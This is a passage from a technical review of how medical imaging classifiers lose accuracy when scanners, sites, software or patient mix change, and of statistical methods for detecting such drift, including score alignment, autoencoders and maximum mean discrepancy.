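Some images have a higher expected loss because the classifier learned little about them. Training usually minimises the average loss over the training set, and rare kinds of image have little effect on that average. In the example, cutting the error on bedside X-rays from 25% to 15% would reduce the average error by half a percentage point, the same as cutting the error on department X-rays from 8% to about 7.5%. Dombrowski and colleagues make the related point that a model trained this way can perform poorly on under-represented groups of patients even when its average performance is good. More bedside X-rays in the training set would probably help.

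But part of the 25% may remain no matter how many X-rays the developers add, because bedside X-rays can be ambiguous. If half of the patients with a certain blurred shadow have pneumonia, any classifier will misclassify half of them.

### A changed case mix

A classifier's AUC changes with the mix of patients, even if the classifier gives the exact probability of disease for every image. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, demonstrate this with a model that has one normally distributed predictor and is correct by construction. When they halve the predictor's spread and change nothing else, the probabilities stay correct but the AUC falls from 0.740 to 0.641, because more patients now have middling risks and fewer have very high or very low ones.

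They then keep the original spread and weaken the link between predictor and disease, which is a concept shift. The AUC is again 0.641, so one cannot tell from the AUC alone whether the patients or P(Y|X) changed. To tell these cases apart, they calculate the AUC implied by the model's scores, assuming the scores are calibrated. This implied AUC falls with the observed AUC when only the spread changes, but stays at 0.740 when the link weakens. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* uses a similar benchmark, and also suggests comparing the standard deviation of the model's raw scores in the two populations.

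Van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under any covariate shift that adds no new kinds of case, because its miscalibration is zero for every input and so averages zero in any mix. Real models are miscalibrated on some inputs, so their average miscalibration can change with the mix. If scores are right for department X-rays but 10 points too low for bedside ones, the average gap is half a point when 5% of the X-rays are bedside and 4 points when 40% are.

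After a prevalence shift, the pattern reverses, so AUC stays stable while calibration changes. Van Amsterdam expects this for many diagnostic models. In published validations of cardiovascular models, AUC varied much less for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models.

van Amsterdam also argues that if both AUC and calibration stay the same, the two settings were not meaningfully different. This goes too far, as a footnote in the paper itself concedes by describing shifts whose effects on AUC cancel out. The table shows such a shift for a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right and whose threshold is 50%.

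| Probability of pneumonia given the image | Images before | With pneumonia | Images after | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 600 | 30 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

The AUC falls only slightly, from 0.858 to 0.854, and specificity stays at 99%. Sensitivity drops from 53% to 38% because the classifier flags only the bottom row, and most of the additional pneumonia cases are in the middle row. If the developers chose the 50% threshold by weighing the harms of false positives and false negatives, it is still the right threshold for each patient. A hospital that needs to catch more cases would have to accept more false positives than it did before.

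### Scores that move past a fixed threshold

Sensitivity and specificity can also change because the scores shift. Suppose a classifier's raw scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for women without breast cancer and one centred on 2 for women with it, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and the AUC is 0.92. If a software update to the mammography machine adds 0.5 to every score, the AUC stays at 0.92, but sensitivity rises to 93% and specificity falls to 69%. Among 1,000 women, 10 of them with cancer, the classifier would find about one more cancer and produce 305 false positives instead of 157. An update that lowered every score by 0.5 would reduce sensitivity to 69% and raise specificity to 93%.

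This is easier to fix than sparse training data, because the classifier still ranks the women as well as before. Raising the threshold to 1.5 restores the old figures exactly. But someone has to know that the scores have moved, and they can't learn this from a report that gives only the AUC.

Whether this is a covariate shift depends on how much the old and new images overlap. If the updated images don't resemble any in the development set, P(Y|X) may well be unchanged, but reweighting fails because there are no similar old images to reweight. If they do overlap, P(Y|X) has changed, as in the earlier example of brightened chest X-rays, so reweighting the old images fails there too.

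### A bound on the production error

Theorists have asked how bad the production error can get, given what can be measured without labels. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their first theorem limits the production error of a classifier h to the sum of three terms:

ε_prod(h) ≤ ε_dev(h) + d₁ + (average change in labelling)

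The first term is the development error. The second, d₁, is twice the largest difference between the two periods in the frequency of any set of images. The last is the average change in P(Y=1|X), which is zero under covariate shift. In the chest X-ray example, the share of bedside images differs by 35 percentage points, so d₁ is 0.70 and the bound is 79%, while the true error is 14.8%. With real images, d₁ is also hard to use because no finite sample is enough to estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions.

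Their second theorem replaces d₁ with something measurable:

ε_prod(h) ≤ ε_dev(h) + ½d̂ + C + λ

Any two classifiers from the family under consideration, such as all linear classifiers, disagree on some fraction of development images and some fraction of production images. d̂ is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all such pairs. It ignores differences between the images that could not affect the errors of any classifier in the family. Finding the largest difference exactly is usually too hard, so Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart and calculate a distance from its error. The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it separates the sets perfectly. As they acknowledge, this distance can be smaller than d̂, so using it in the formula no longer gives a guaranteed bound.

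C allows for chance differences between finite samples. It shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows and increases with the flexibility of the family. For the linear classifiers in their experiments, with 1,600 input features, C would still be about 0.86 with a million unlabelled images from each period. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee would be nearly worthless, and image networks are far more flexible. The theory is more useful as a rough guide. When they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on clothing reviews, the error was higher for product types that were further from clothing by their approximate measure of distance.

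The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, development plus production, that any single classifier in the family could achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well in both periods. Calculating λ requires production labels, because it includes that classifier's production error. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for product reviews, where "excellent" is praise whatever the product. They add that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old classifier.

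A hospital has less reason to assume that λ is small. Suppose its images stay the same but its radiologists revise their criteria and reverse the label on 20% of them. Any classifier must then be wrong about each of those images under either the old criteria or the new ones, so λ is at least 0.20. The revision would not affect the development error, d̂ or C.

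## Measured effects of new scanners and sites on performance

When researchers run a trained classifier on images from a new scanner or hospital, its AUC often stays about the same, but its sensitivity and specificity at the original threshold change a lot. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening. In chest X-rays, the AUC itself can fall sharply.

### One classifier on four makes of mammography machine

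In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a standard neural network to detect breast cancer on 12,285 cases from a British research collection. They set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 screening cases from Hologic machines in the UK. They then ran the unchanged network on about 4,000 cases from each of three other makes of machine: IMS Giotto in Hungary, and Siemens and GE in the UK. The cancer labels came from biopsies.

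The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed on each. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, summarises the two measures. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On the Giotto machines the index was 0.295, so sensitivity and specificity averaged only 65%. A correction that used no labels raised it to 0.651, an average of 83%.

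The correction barely changed the index on the other two makes, from 0.599 to 0.594 for Siemens and from 0.644 to 0.640 for GE. The old threshold may still have suited those machines poorly, because a gain in sensitivity can offset a loss in specificity. In the earlier example of two bell curves centred on 0 and 2, with a threshold of 1, sensitivity and specificity are both 84% and the index is 0.68. If a new machine adds 0.25 to every score, sensitivity rises to 89% and specificity falls to 77%. This increases the number of false positives by over 40%, but the index only drops to 0.67.

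The researchers repeated the test on pathology slides, training a second network on 302,436 small patches of tissue from three hospitals and running it on patches from two others that stain their slides differently. Again, the AUC stayed about the same while the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. As before, Youden's index barely reflected the shift, at 0.868 before correction and 0.864 after for one hospital, and 0.859 and 0.863 for the other. Half of the patches in every set showed cancer, so a difference in prevalence cannot explain the shift. The mammography comparison is harder to interpret because the Giotto images came from another country as well as another machine, and 2.5% of the reference images were positive, compared with 1.8% to 1.9% of the others.

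### Correcting the scores without labels

The correction, which Roschewitz and colleagues call unsupervised prediction alignment, borrows an old technique for standardising the brightness of images and applies it to the classifier's scores. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the reference set and on a batch of recent, unlabelled images from one new scanner. For each set, work out the cumulative distribution, meaning the share of images that score at or below each value.
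2. Pair up the scores that have the same cumulative share in the two sets.
3. Convert every later score from that scanner to its partner on the reference scale, filling in between the pairs with straight lines. Then apply the old threshold.

Suppose the two sets give these scores:

| Share of images at or below the score | Reference scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
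| 95% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A threshold of 0.40 flags 10% of the reference images but about 27% of those from the new scanner. Alignment converts a score of 0.55 from the new scanner to 0.40, and a score of 0.375, halfway between 0.20 and 0.55, to 0.25. The same threshold then flags 10% of the new images too.

Raising the threshold to 0.55 for the new scanner would flag exactly the same images as alignment does. But alignment also puts the scores back on their old scale, which matters to anyone who reads the score itself. In the paper's example, the expected calibration error, an average gap between scores and observed frequencies, was 0.13 on the reference set, 0.29 on a new scanner and 0.14 after alignment. Even 0.13 is a large gap when only 2.5% of images are positive. It probably arose because 22.7% of the training images were positive, so the network learned to produce scores that are too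 high for screening. Alignment does not correct this error, because it only restores the calibration of the reference set.

About 250 unlabelled cases, or 1,000 images, were enough to restore the balance on all the mammography sets. With 500 cases, which many screening sites collect within days, the method performed close to its best. The researchers fit a separate conversion for each scanner. If a hospital pooled its scanners, the overall distribution would shift whenever one was out of service, and an update to one machine would disturb the scores of all the others.

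They also simulated changes over time, starting with 250 cases a week and refitting the conversion every week on the previous two weeks of images. In one simulation a Giotto machine gradually replaced a Hologic one, in another it joined the Hologic machine, and in a third they sharpened the Hologic images to imitate a software update. In all three, the balance drifted substantially without alignment but stayed close to even with it. With the two-week window, a sudden update goes uncorrected in its first week and is only partly corrected in its second. Sharpening is also only a simple stand-in for a real update.

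### When alignment removes a real change

Alignment assumes that the AUC has not fallen with the change of scanner and that prevalence is roughly the same in both sets. It never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a classifier that has become worse at ranking images. It also returns the share of flagged images to its old level regardless of why that share changed, including when prevalence differs.

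A hypothetical chest X-ray classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Pneumonia becomes more common one winter, while the scanner, the classifier and the appearance of the disease stay the same.

| 1,000 X-rays | Pneumonia cases flagged | False positives | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 4% prevalence | 32 of 40 | 96 of 960 | 128 |
| Winter, 20% prevalence, no alignment | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 240 |
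| Winter, 20% prevalence, with alignment | 110 of 200 | 18 of 800 | 128 |

The uncorrected classifier flags more X-rays in winter, as it should, because more patients are ill. Alignment lowers the scores until the classifier flags 128 X-rays again, as if the scanner had caused the increase. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 55%, so 50 patients with pneumonia lose their flags. The last row is calculated by assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, but sensitivity could not exceed 64% under any distribution, because there are only 128 flags for 200 patients with pneumonia.

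The difference in prevalence between the mammography sets was too small to do this. At that study's sensitivity and specificity, it would change the share of flagged images by about half a percentage point.

If a hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to that prevalence before aligning the scores. Distinguishing a rise in prevalence from a scanner effect requires a separate analysis. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a score change is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other causes. Some of the researchers work for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which sells a mammography classifier and would benefit from an easy fix, though some of the least favorable evidence also concerns the company's product.

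### Fixed thresholds at working screening services

In the first Grampian study, the share of women flagged by Kheiron's classifier, Mia, jumped suddenly, and the researchers traced the jumps to a software update on the mammography machines. They had run Mia on stored mammograms of 55,916 women from 2016 to 2019, including 450 whose cancer had been found by screening. Kheiron had fixed a threshold in advance, but it had evaluated Mia only on an older model of Hologic machine than the one used in the study.

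Mia's AUC was an excellent 0.95, but at the company's threshold it flagged 47.7% of the women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. The company then received a labelled sample of the local mammograms and chose a new threshold. When the researchers plotted the monthly results at that threshold, they found that Mia flagged between 8% and 13% of women a month on machines with the old software and between 24% and 39% on machines with the updated software. The company eventually set separate thresholds of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new.

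The table compares the results in a test set of 45,444 women, 303 of whom had a cancer that screening found.

| Reader | Cancers flagged | Women flagged without such a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 298 | 21,631 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 | 5,619 |
| First human reader | 261 | 2,185 |

With the new thresholds, Mia produced about 16,000 fewer false positives but detected 21 fewer cancers. The study reports a single AUC for the whole period, so it does not show whether the update only shifted the scores or also made Mia somewhat worse at ranking the women by likelihood of cancer.

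Kelly and colleagues provide the best evidence of a classifier that kept its performance across sites. They ran Google's system on stored mammograms of nearly 116,000 women from five NHS screening services, taken on machines from three manufacturers. Its sensitivity was 54% and its specificity 94%, compared with 44% and 95% for the first human reader, and the results held up at all five services. But the team had tuned a separate threshold for each service on earlier images from that service, so the study shows that one network can work at many sites, but not that it can do so with a single threshold.

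Their live trial in London tested how such a threshold performs as it ages. The system read new mammograms at 12 sites belonging to two of the services, without showing its results to the radiologists. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on older images from these services. After about two weeks, however, the share of women the system flagged was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

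Kelly and colleagues had no cancer outcomes yet, so they reset the thresholds to lower the share of women flagged, aiming for no more than two percentage points above the first reader's rate. After the reset, one service flagged 6.7% and met the target. The other still flagged 10.0%, more than five points above its first reader. With only a few hundred women a week, the rates varied so much that the team found drift hard to follow.

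The newer Hologic machines probably explain part of the excess, because in the older images the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on the newer machines and 6.3% of those scanned on the older ones. The human readers had also become more specific, which widened the gap between their rates and the system's. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset than before it, so even a comparison within the trial mixes the effect of the new thresholds with a change in prevalence.

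A new version of the classifier can also cause a jump in flags, even when the images stay the same. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, describes an update to one commercial product that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A hospital that sees more flags needs to know whether the scanner's software or the classifier's changed.

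### One threshold for several machines

Many screening programmes use several makes of machine, so a single threshold can be wrong for some of them from the first day. In Switzerland, Blum and colleagues found that the classifier gave images from Philips machines much lower scores than images from other makes. With one threshold of 23 out of 100 for the whole programme, it flagged 5% of women scanned on Philips machines and about 23% of those scanned on the others. The researchers found that the best threshold was 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips.

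| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, shared threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 87.8% | 76.9% | 87.6% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 95.4% | 92.0% |

With separate thresholds, the classifier raised almost a third fewer flags in total and found slightly more cancers. Blum and colleagues still call the performance on Philips machines poor and suggest withdrawing the classifier from such a device if necessary. They suspect that it was trained on few Philips images, since an executive of the company told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This is plausible, and radiologists had found 33 of the 35 Philips cancers, so the cancers were not unusually hard to see. But with only 35 cancers, the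 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% runs from 60% to 90%, so chance could account for the remaining gap. The researchers also chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same women, which makes all the figures in the "own threshold" columns too favourable.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used a dataset that included more than 6,000 women with cancer from three Swedish regions. For each of three classifiers, they found the threshold that matched the cancer detection of two radiologists on one make of machine, then deliberately applied it to images from another make. With thresholds set on GE images, the classifiers produced 63% to 442% more false positives on Philips images than with the correct thresholds, and found 11% to 33% more cancers. Using Philips thresholds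 on GE images reduced false positives by 39% to 78% and cancers found by 13% to 33%. The images and diagnoses were real, but no clinic ever used these thresholds.

All three classifiers also had a higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images, so scores moving past a threshold don't explain all of the difference in performance. One region used Philips machines and the other two used GE, so the effects of make and region are hard to separate. Schurz and colleagues argue that the women were similar across the regions. They also found differences between the two GE regions, which they suspect come from the particular machine models and software versions.

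The classifiers in Sweden needed a higher threshold for Philips machines than for GE machines, but the classifier in Switzerland needed a lower one. The adjustment depends on the classifier as well as the make of machine, so a hospital cannot use a standard adjustment for each make.

In Grampian, two software versions on one machine model needed separate thresholds, and the number of thresholds to maintain could become a problem. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 UK machines between January 2023 and February 2024 for *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output of AI Software*. The machines were of seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use at once, for a total of 36 combinations of model and version. This total doesn't include differences in image-processing settings or in radiation dose, which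 on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. They did not run a classifier on the images, so nobody knows how many of these combinations would need their own threshold.

### Losses in ranking

Chest X-ray classifiers have performed worse on outside data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish. They tuned each network's thresholds on the collection it was trained on, then tested it unchanged on the other three. Most networks flagged nearly every outside image, which gave them very high sensitivity and very low specificity.

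Here the AUC usually fell as well. The table gives some of the results, averaged over six labels.

| Network | Training collection | AUC at home | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | PadChest (Spain) | 0.944 | 0.646 on CheXpert (Stanford) |
| ResNet50 | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.873 | 0.516 on CheXpert |
| ResNet101 | ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 0.913 | 0.895 on PadChest |
| ResNet50 | CheXpert | 0.828 | 0.590 on PadChest |
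| ResNet101 | CheXpert | 0.816 | 0.880 on PadChest |

The last two rows show two closely related networks trained on the same images. On the Spanish collection, one lost most of its ability while the other did better than at its original site. Such losses evidently depend on the details of the network as well as on how much the hospitals differ, so one classifier's test results are a poor guide to how another will perform. Aligning the scores would not have helped the networks that could no longer rank cases correctly.

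Scanners do not explain all of this. X-rays with no finding make up 23% of the study's CheXpert images and 75% of its PadChest images. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, appears in 10% of the CheXpert images and 0.2% of the PadChest images. PadChest has only 48 pneumothorax images, so a test set of one-tenth would contain about five, yet they count for a sixth of the average. The labels also vary in meaning. For the "lung cancer" category, Rafferty and Rajan used the label for any lung lesion in two collections and the labels for masses and nodules in the others. However, the fall to 0.516 happened between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which were labelled by the same software. The collections' curators also shrank the images and adjusted the contrast differently, which may be part of the explanation.

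In a review of other work, Kumar and Blaivas describe AUC drops of several points as common when an ultrasound classifier moves to handheld devices or another manufacturer's machines. One of them is affiliated with an ultrasound AI company.

A classifier's published AUC only weakly predicts its AUC in a new programme, even in mammography. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.890, but the 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from 0.731 to 0.960. The studies used different classifiers, so this spread does not measure how a new scanner affects any one classifier.

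### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on a huge and varied set of images and then adapt to many tasks. In pathology, where most research on scanner effects in these models has been done, they remain sensitive to the scanner even after training on slides from many laboratories. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested several on images from multiple scanners and found scanner bias when they were used to predict from lung cancer slides whether the tumour carries a mutation in the EGFR gene. Adding a term to the training objective to reduce the scanner's influence improved results across scanners without making the predictions worse.

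The cleanest comparisons scan the same glass slide on several scanners, so the patients, prevalence and true diagnosis cannot differ. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used rescans from five scanners and found that two foundation models produced different embeddings for the same tissue depending on the scanner. Their correction reduced the average distance between the embeddings by only 16% to 39%.

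A change of stain or scanner can shift an image's embedding without causing a diagnostic error, because the classifier may ignore the values that change. Some evidence suggests, however, that these shifts do affect performance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training to reduce the effects of stain and scanner made foundation models more consistent and improved their performance on downstream tasks.

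### What else changed along with the images

None of these comparisons of hospitals and machines tested directly whether P(Y|X) stayed the same. Most of them also changed something besides the scanner.

| Comparison | Simulated or observed | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Roschewitz and colleagues, three new makes | Real images, simulated deployment | Country for one make, and slightly lower prevalence |
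| Roschewitz and colleagues, sharpened images | Simulated | Nothing by design, since the images came from the same scanner and population |
| First Grampian study | Real update at working units, classifier run afterwards | Different women before and after |
| Kelly and colleagues, London trial | Observed live, results hidden from readers | Eight years, case mix, and the readers' own habits |
| Blum and colleagues | Real machines in routine use, classifier run afterwards | Breast density, and screen-detected cancer rates from 3.9 to 5.7 per 1,000 |
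| Schurz and colleagues | Real images, simulated threshold errors | Region |
| Rafferty and Rajan | Public collections standing in for hospitals | Patients, prevalence, labelling and file processing |

The Grampian result is the most convincing observed result because the update dates were staggered. The London trial is closer to real use but harder to interpret.

The definition of a cancer case can affect measured sensitivity more than the choice of scanner does. Kelly and colleagues report that the same system, on the same mammograms, had a sensitivity of 91% when only cancers found at that screening visit were counted and 54% when all cancers found within 39 months were counted. In the Swedish data, the sensitivity of two radiologists falls from 93% with one year of follow-up to 54% with three. A hospital that compared last year's mammograms with an older set that had three years of follow-up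 could therefore see a large improvement in sensitivity even if neither the images nor the classifier had changed.

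## Detecting change in the images

An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so detectors that work on images first reduce each image to one number, or at most a few hundred. They then test whether those numbers have the same distribution in the monitoring window as in the reference set.

Detecting drift is different from looking for odd images one at a time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), a study of satellite images, calls the two tasks window-level and sample-level detection. A rise in the share of bedside X-rays from 5% to 40% is drift even if every one of them looks ordinary, whereas a single upside-down chest X-ray is just an odd image. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the responses also differ. After drift, a hospital may retrain or withdraw the classifier, while after one odd image it only needs to distrust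 the result for that image.

### Rebuilding error

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train both on development images to minimize the rebuilding error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Because the code is much shorter than the image, the network has to rely on regularities in the development images, such as the spacing of ribs. It should rebuild images that lack these regularities less accurately, so a hospital can check for change by comparing the errors on new images with those recorded on the reference set.

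An autoencoder can also reconstruct an unfamiliar image with low error. Suppose images have four pixels, and the development images are all nearly uniform grey, with pixel brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average brightness and use it for all four pixels. It reconstructs the ordinary image (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5) as four pixels of 0.5, with an error of 0.005. An image with a sharp edge, (0, 0, 1, 1), has an error of 0.25, so the detector can flag it. But a completely white image, (1, 1, 1, 1), has an error of zero, although it is much brighter than any development image.

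Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder perfectly rebuilds some images that lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Such a network perfectly rebuilds any weighted sum of a few basic patterns, however large the weights. Bouman and Heskes also found the failure in an ordinary non-linear autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By searching through the possible codes, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, whereas the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. The failure did not appear with every choice of digits or random starting weights, so it is hard to rule out in advance.

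Ordinary unfamiliar images, not just ones found by a deliberate search, can also have low reconstruction errors. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and found that it also rebuilt plain black images and characters from other alphabets. It failed on a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy everything. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), a network trained only on zeros rebuilt some other digits with less error than it had on about half of the new zeros.

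A longer code can make an autoencoder worse at detecting unfamiliar images, because a network with enough capacity can learn to copy any input. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports that networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles also copied pictures of house numbers, and that the usual ways of restricting the network did not prevent this. During training, Yoon and colleagues' method generates images that the network rebuilds too easily and raises the error on them, which made outlier detection much better in their tests.

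A change in the images can lower the reconstruction error as well as raise it. For example, a software update that suppresses noise makes images simpler, so the error may well fall. A monitor that flags only rising errors would miss this change, or even indicate that the images had become more typical. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids this problem because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions in either direction.

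Another option is to discard the rebuilt image and compare the codes. Soin and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, reasoning that a code describes an image in more detail than a single error does. They used a variational autoencoder, which gives similar images similar codes, and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each number in the code. In one experiment, they added side views to a stream of frontal X-rays, the only view their classifier was trained on. The autoencoder had also been trained on side views, so it could probably rebuild them well and the error would have changed little. The codes could still differ, because side views look different from frontal ones.

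### The RapidRead deployment

RapidRead, the veterinary system introduced earlier, is one of the few deployed classifiers with a published drift result. Fitzke and colleagues trained it to report 41 findings, using the roughly 2.7 million X-rays left after filtering. They combined training on labels, which a language program extracted from radiologists' reports, with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from the images alone.

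Fitzke and colleagues monitored the images that arrived after release by comparing an autoencoder's reconstruction errors from week to week. The errors hardly changed. The researchers attribute this partly to the diversity of the training data, which is plausible because one more clinic adds little new to a collection that already covers thousands of clinics.

They also ran a test with images from only a few organisations, which lack this diversity. Such a test is necessary because errors could also stay flat if the autoencoder rebuilds changed images as accurately as unchanged ones. But a few organisations can differ from the rest in their machines, breeds and region all at once, so this test cannot replace comparing one clinic's images before and after a known change.

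An average over the whole network can also hide a large change at one clinic. A network that receives 15,000 images a day from some 3,500 clinics gets 105,000 a week, or about 30 per clinic. If one clinic buys a new detector and the reconstruction error on its images rises by a full standard deviation, the network's weekly average rises by only about 1/3,500 of a standard deviation.

| Images compared | Rise in average error | Normal weekly variation in the average | Rise divided by variation |
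|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own 30 | 1 standard deviation | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| All 105,000 | 0.0003 standard deviations | 0.0031 | 0.09 |

A change at one clinic is obvious in that clinic's own images but too small to notice in the average across all clinics. About 32 clinics would have to change in the same way in the same week to move the overall average by three times its normal variation. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out, for example if one clinic's new machine produces noisier images and another's produces smoother ones.

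The flat errors are therefore good evidence that no large change affected many clinics at once, provided the autoencoder would have detected one. They are weak evidence about any single clinic and do not show whether P(Y|X) stayed the same.

Later accounts of RapidRead cover its size and accuracy more than drift. Antech, which sells it, announced a version for dental X-rays in 2025 and gave its accuracy as 98%. Antech's product page now lists 16 million training images. If the company retrained the classifier on a much wider collection, it would need a new reference set, and the 2021 result would not apply to the new version. That result appears to be the only one published on drift in the system.

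Independent evidence on veterinary classifiers in general is less favorable than the companies' figures. *Pilot study* (2026) submitted X-rays from 53 dogs with confirmed abdominal diagnoses to six commercial services in late 2024 and found deficiencies in their interpretations. Because it tested the services at only one point in time, it cannot show whether drift caused the deficiencies.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

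An image's reconstruction error is a single number, so two very different sets of images can have the same errors. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between the two sets' averages for any function in a family of smooth functions of the embedding.

Nobody has to search through the functions, because the answer follows from the similarities between pairs of images. A kernel k(a, b) gives the similarity of two embeddings. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. For m reference embeddings u and n new embeddings v, the estimate is

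MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(u_i, u_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(v_i, v_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(u_i, v_j)

The first term is the average similarity between two reference images, the second is the average similarity between two new images, and the third is twice the average similarity between a reference image and a new one. If both sets have the same distribution, images are expected to be as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel on average.

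Suppose each embedding is a single number. Three reference images have the values 0, 1 and 2, three new images have 3, 4 and 5, and σ is 1. The similarity is 0.607 at a distance of 1, 0.135 at 2, 0.011 at 3 and nearly 0 beyond that.

- Reference pairs: (0.607 + 0.607 + 0.135)/3 = 0.449
- New pairs: 0.449, because the spacing is the same
- Mixed pairs: one at distance 1, two at 2, three at 3 and three further apart, for an average of 0.101

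MMD² is then 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.70. If the reference images had been 0, 2 and 4 and the new ones 1, 3 and 5, the estimate would have been −0.50. The true MMD² cannot be negative, but an estimate that averages zero when nothing has changed must sometimes fall below zero.

The MMD depends heavily on σ. In the example, every similarity is practically 0 when σ = 0.1 and practically 1 when σ = 100, so in both cases the MMD is close to zero for any arrangement of the six numbers. Many users set σ to the median distance between images, which avoids both extremes but does not guarantee the best sensitivity to a particular change.

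Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels lack this property. One based on squared products, for example, cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. The Gaussian kernel's guarantee applies to the embeddings, not the images, and assumes an unlimited number of embeddings.

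The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the new images and the reference set is smaller when only some of the new images come from a changed source. If that source supplies a fraction ε of the new images and the rest match the reference set, the MMD is ε times what it would be if all the new images came from that source, and MMD² is reduced by a factor of ε². A source that supplies 1% of the images therefore produces one ten-thousandth of the MMD² it would produce alone. Detecting a source with half as large a share takes about four times as many images.

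When the MMD is large, the same similarities help explain why. What Gretton and colleagues call the witness function is an image's average similarity to the reference set minus its average similarity to the new images. The images with the most negative values are the kind that has become more common, so a radiologist or an engineer can look at them first.

### The permutation test

An MMD² of 0.70, like any other distance, is hard to interpret without knowing what values chance would produce. *MID* (2026) measures the distance between sets of scans using vectors that summarise each scan and its outlined organs. New CT scans had a distance of 0.011 from a reference set of 1,105 CT scans from the same collection, even though nothing about them had changed. MRI scans of the same organs had a distance of 0.278, which is large by comparison.

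A permutation test turns this comparison into a p-value:

1. Calculate the MMD between the reference set and the monitoring window.
2. Put all the images into one pool and divide it at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the MMD between these two sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the result is at least as large as the original MMD.

If the images have not changed, the real division into old and new is like any random division, and its MMD should not be unusually large. In the six-image example, there are 20 ways to choose three images out of six. The original division has the largest MMD, and swapping the two sets gives the same value, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With only six images, the p-value cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the two sets do not overlap at all. With five images in each set, there are 252 divisions,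 and the p-value could be as low as 0.008.

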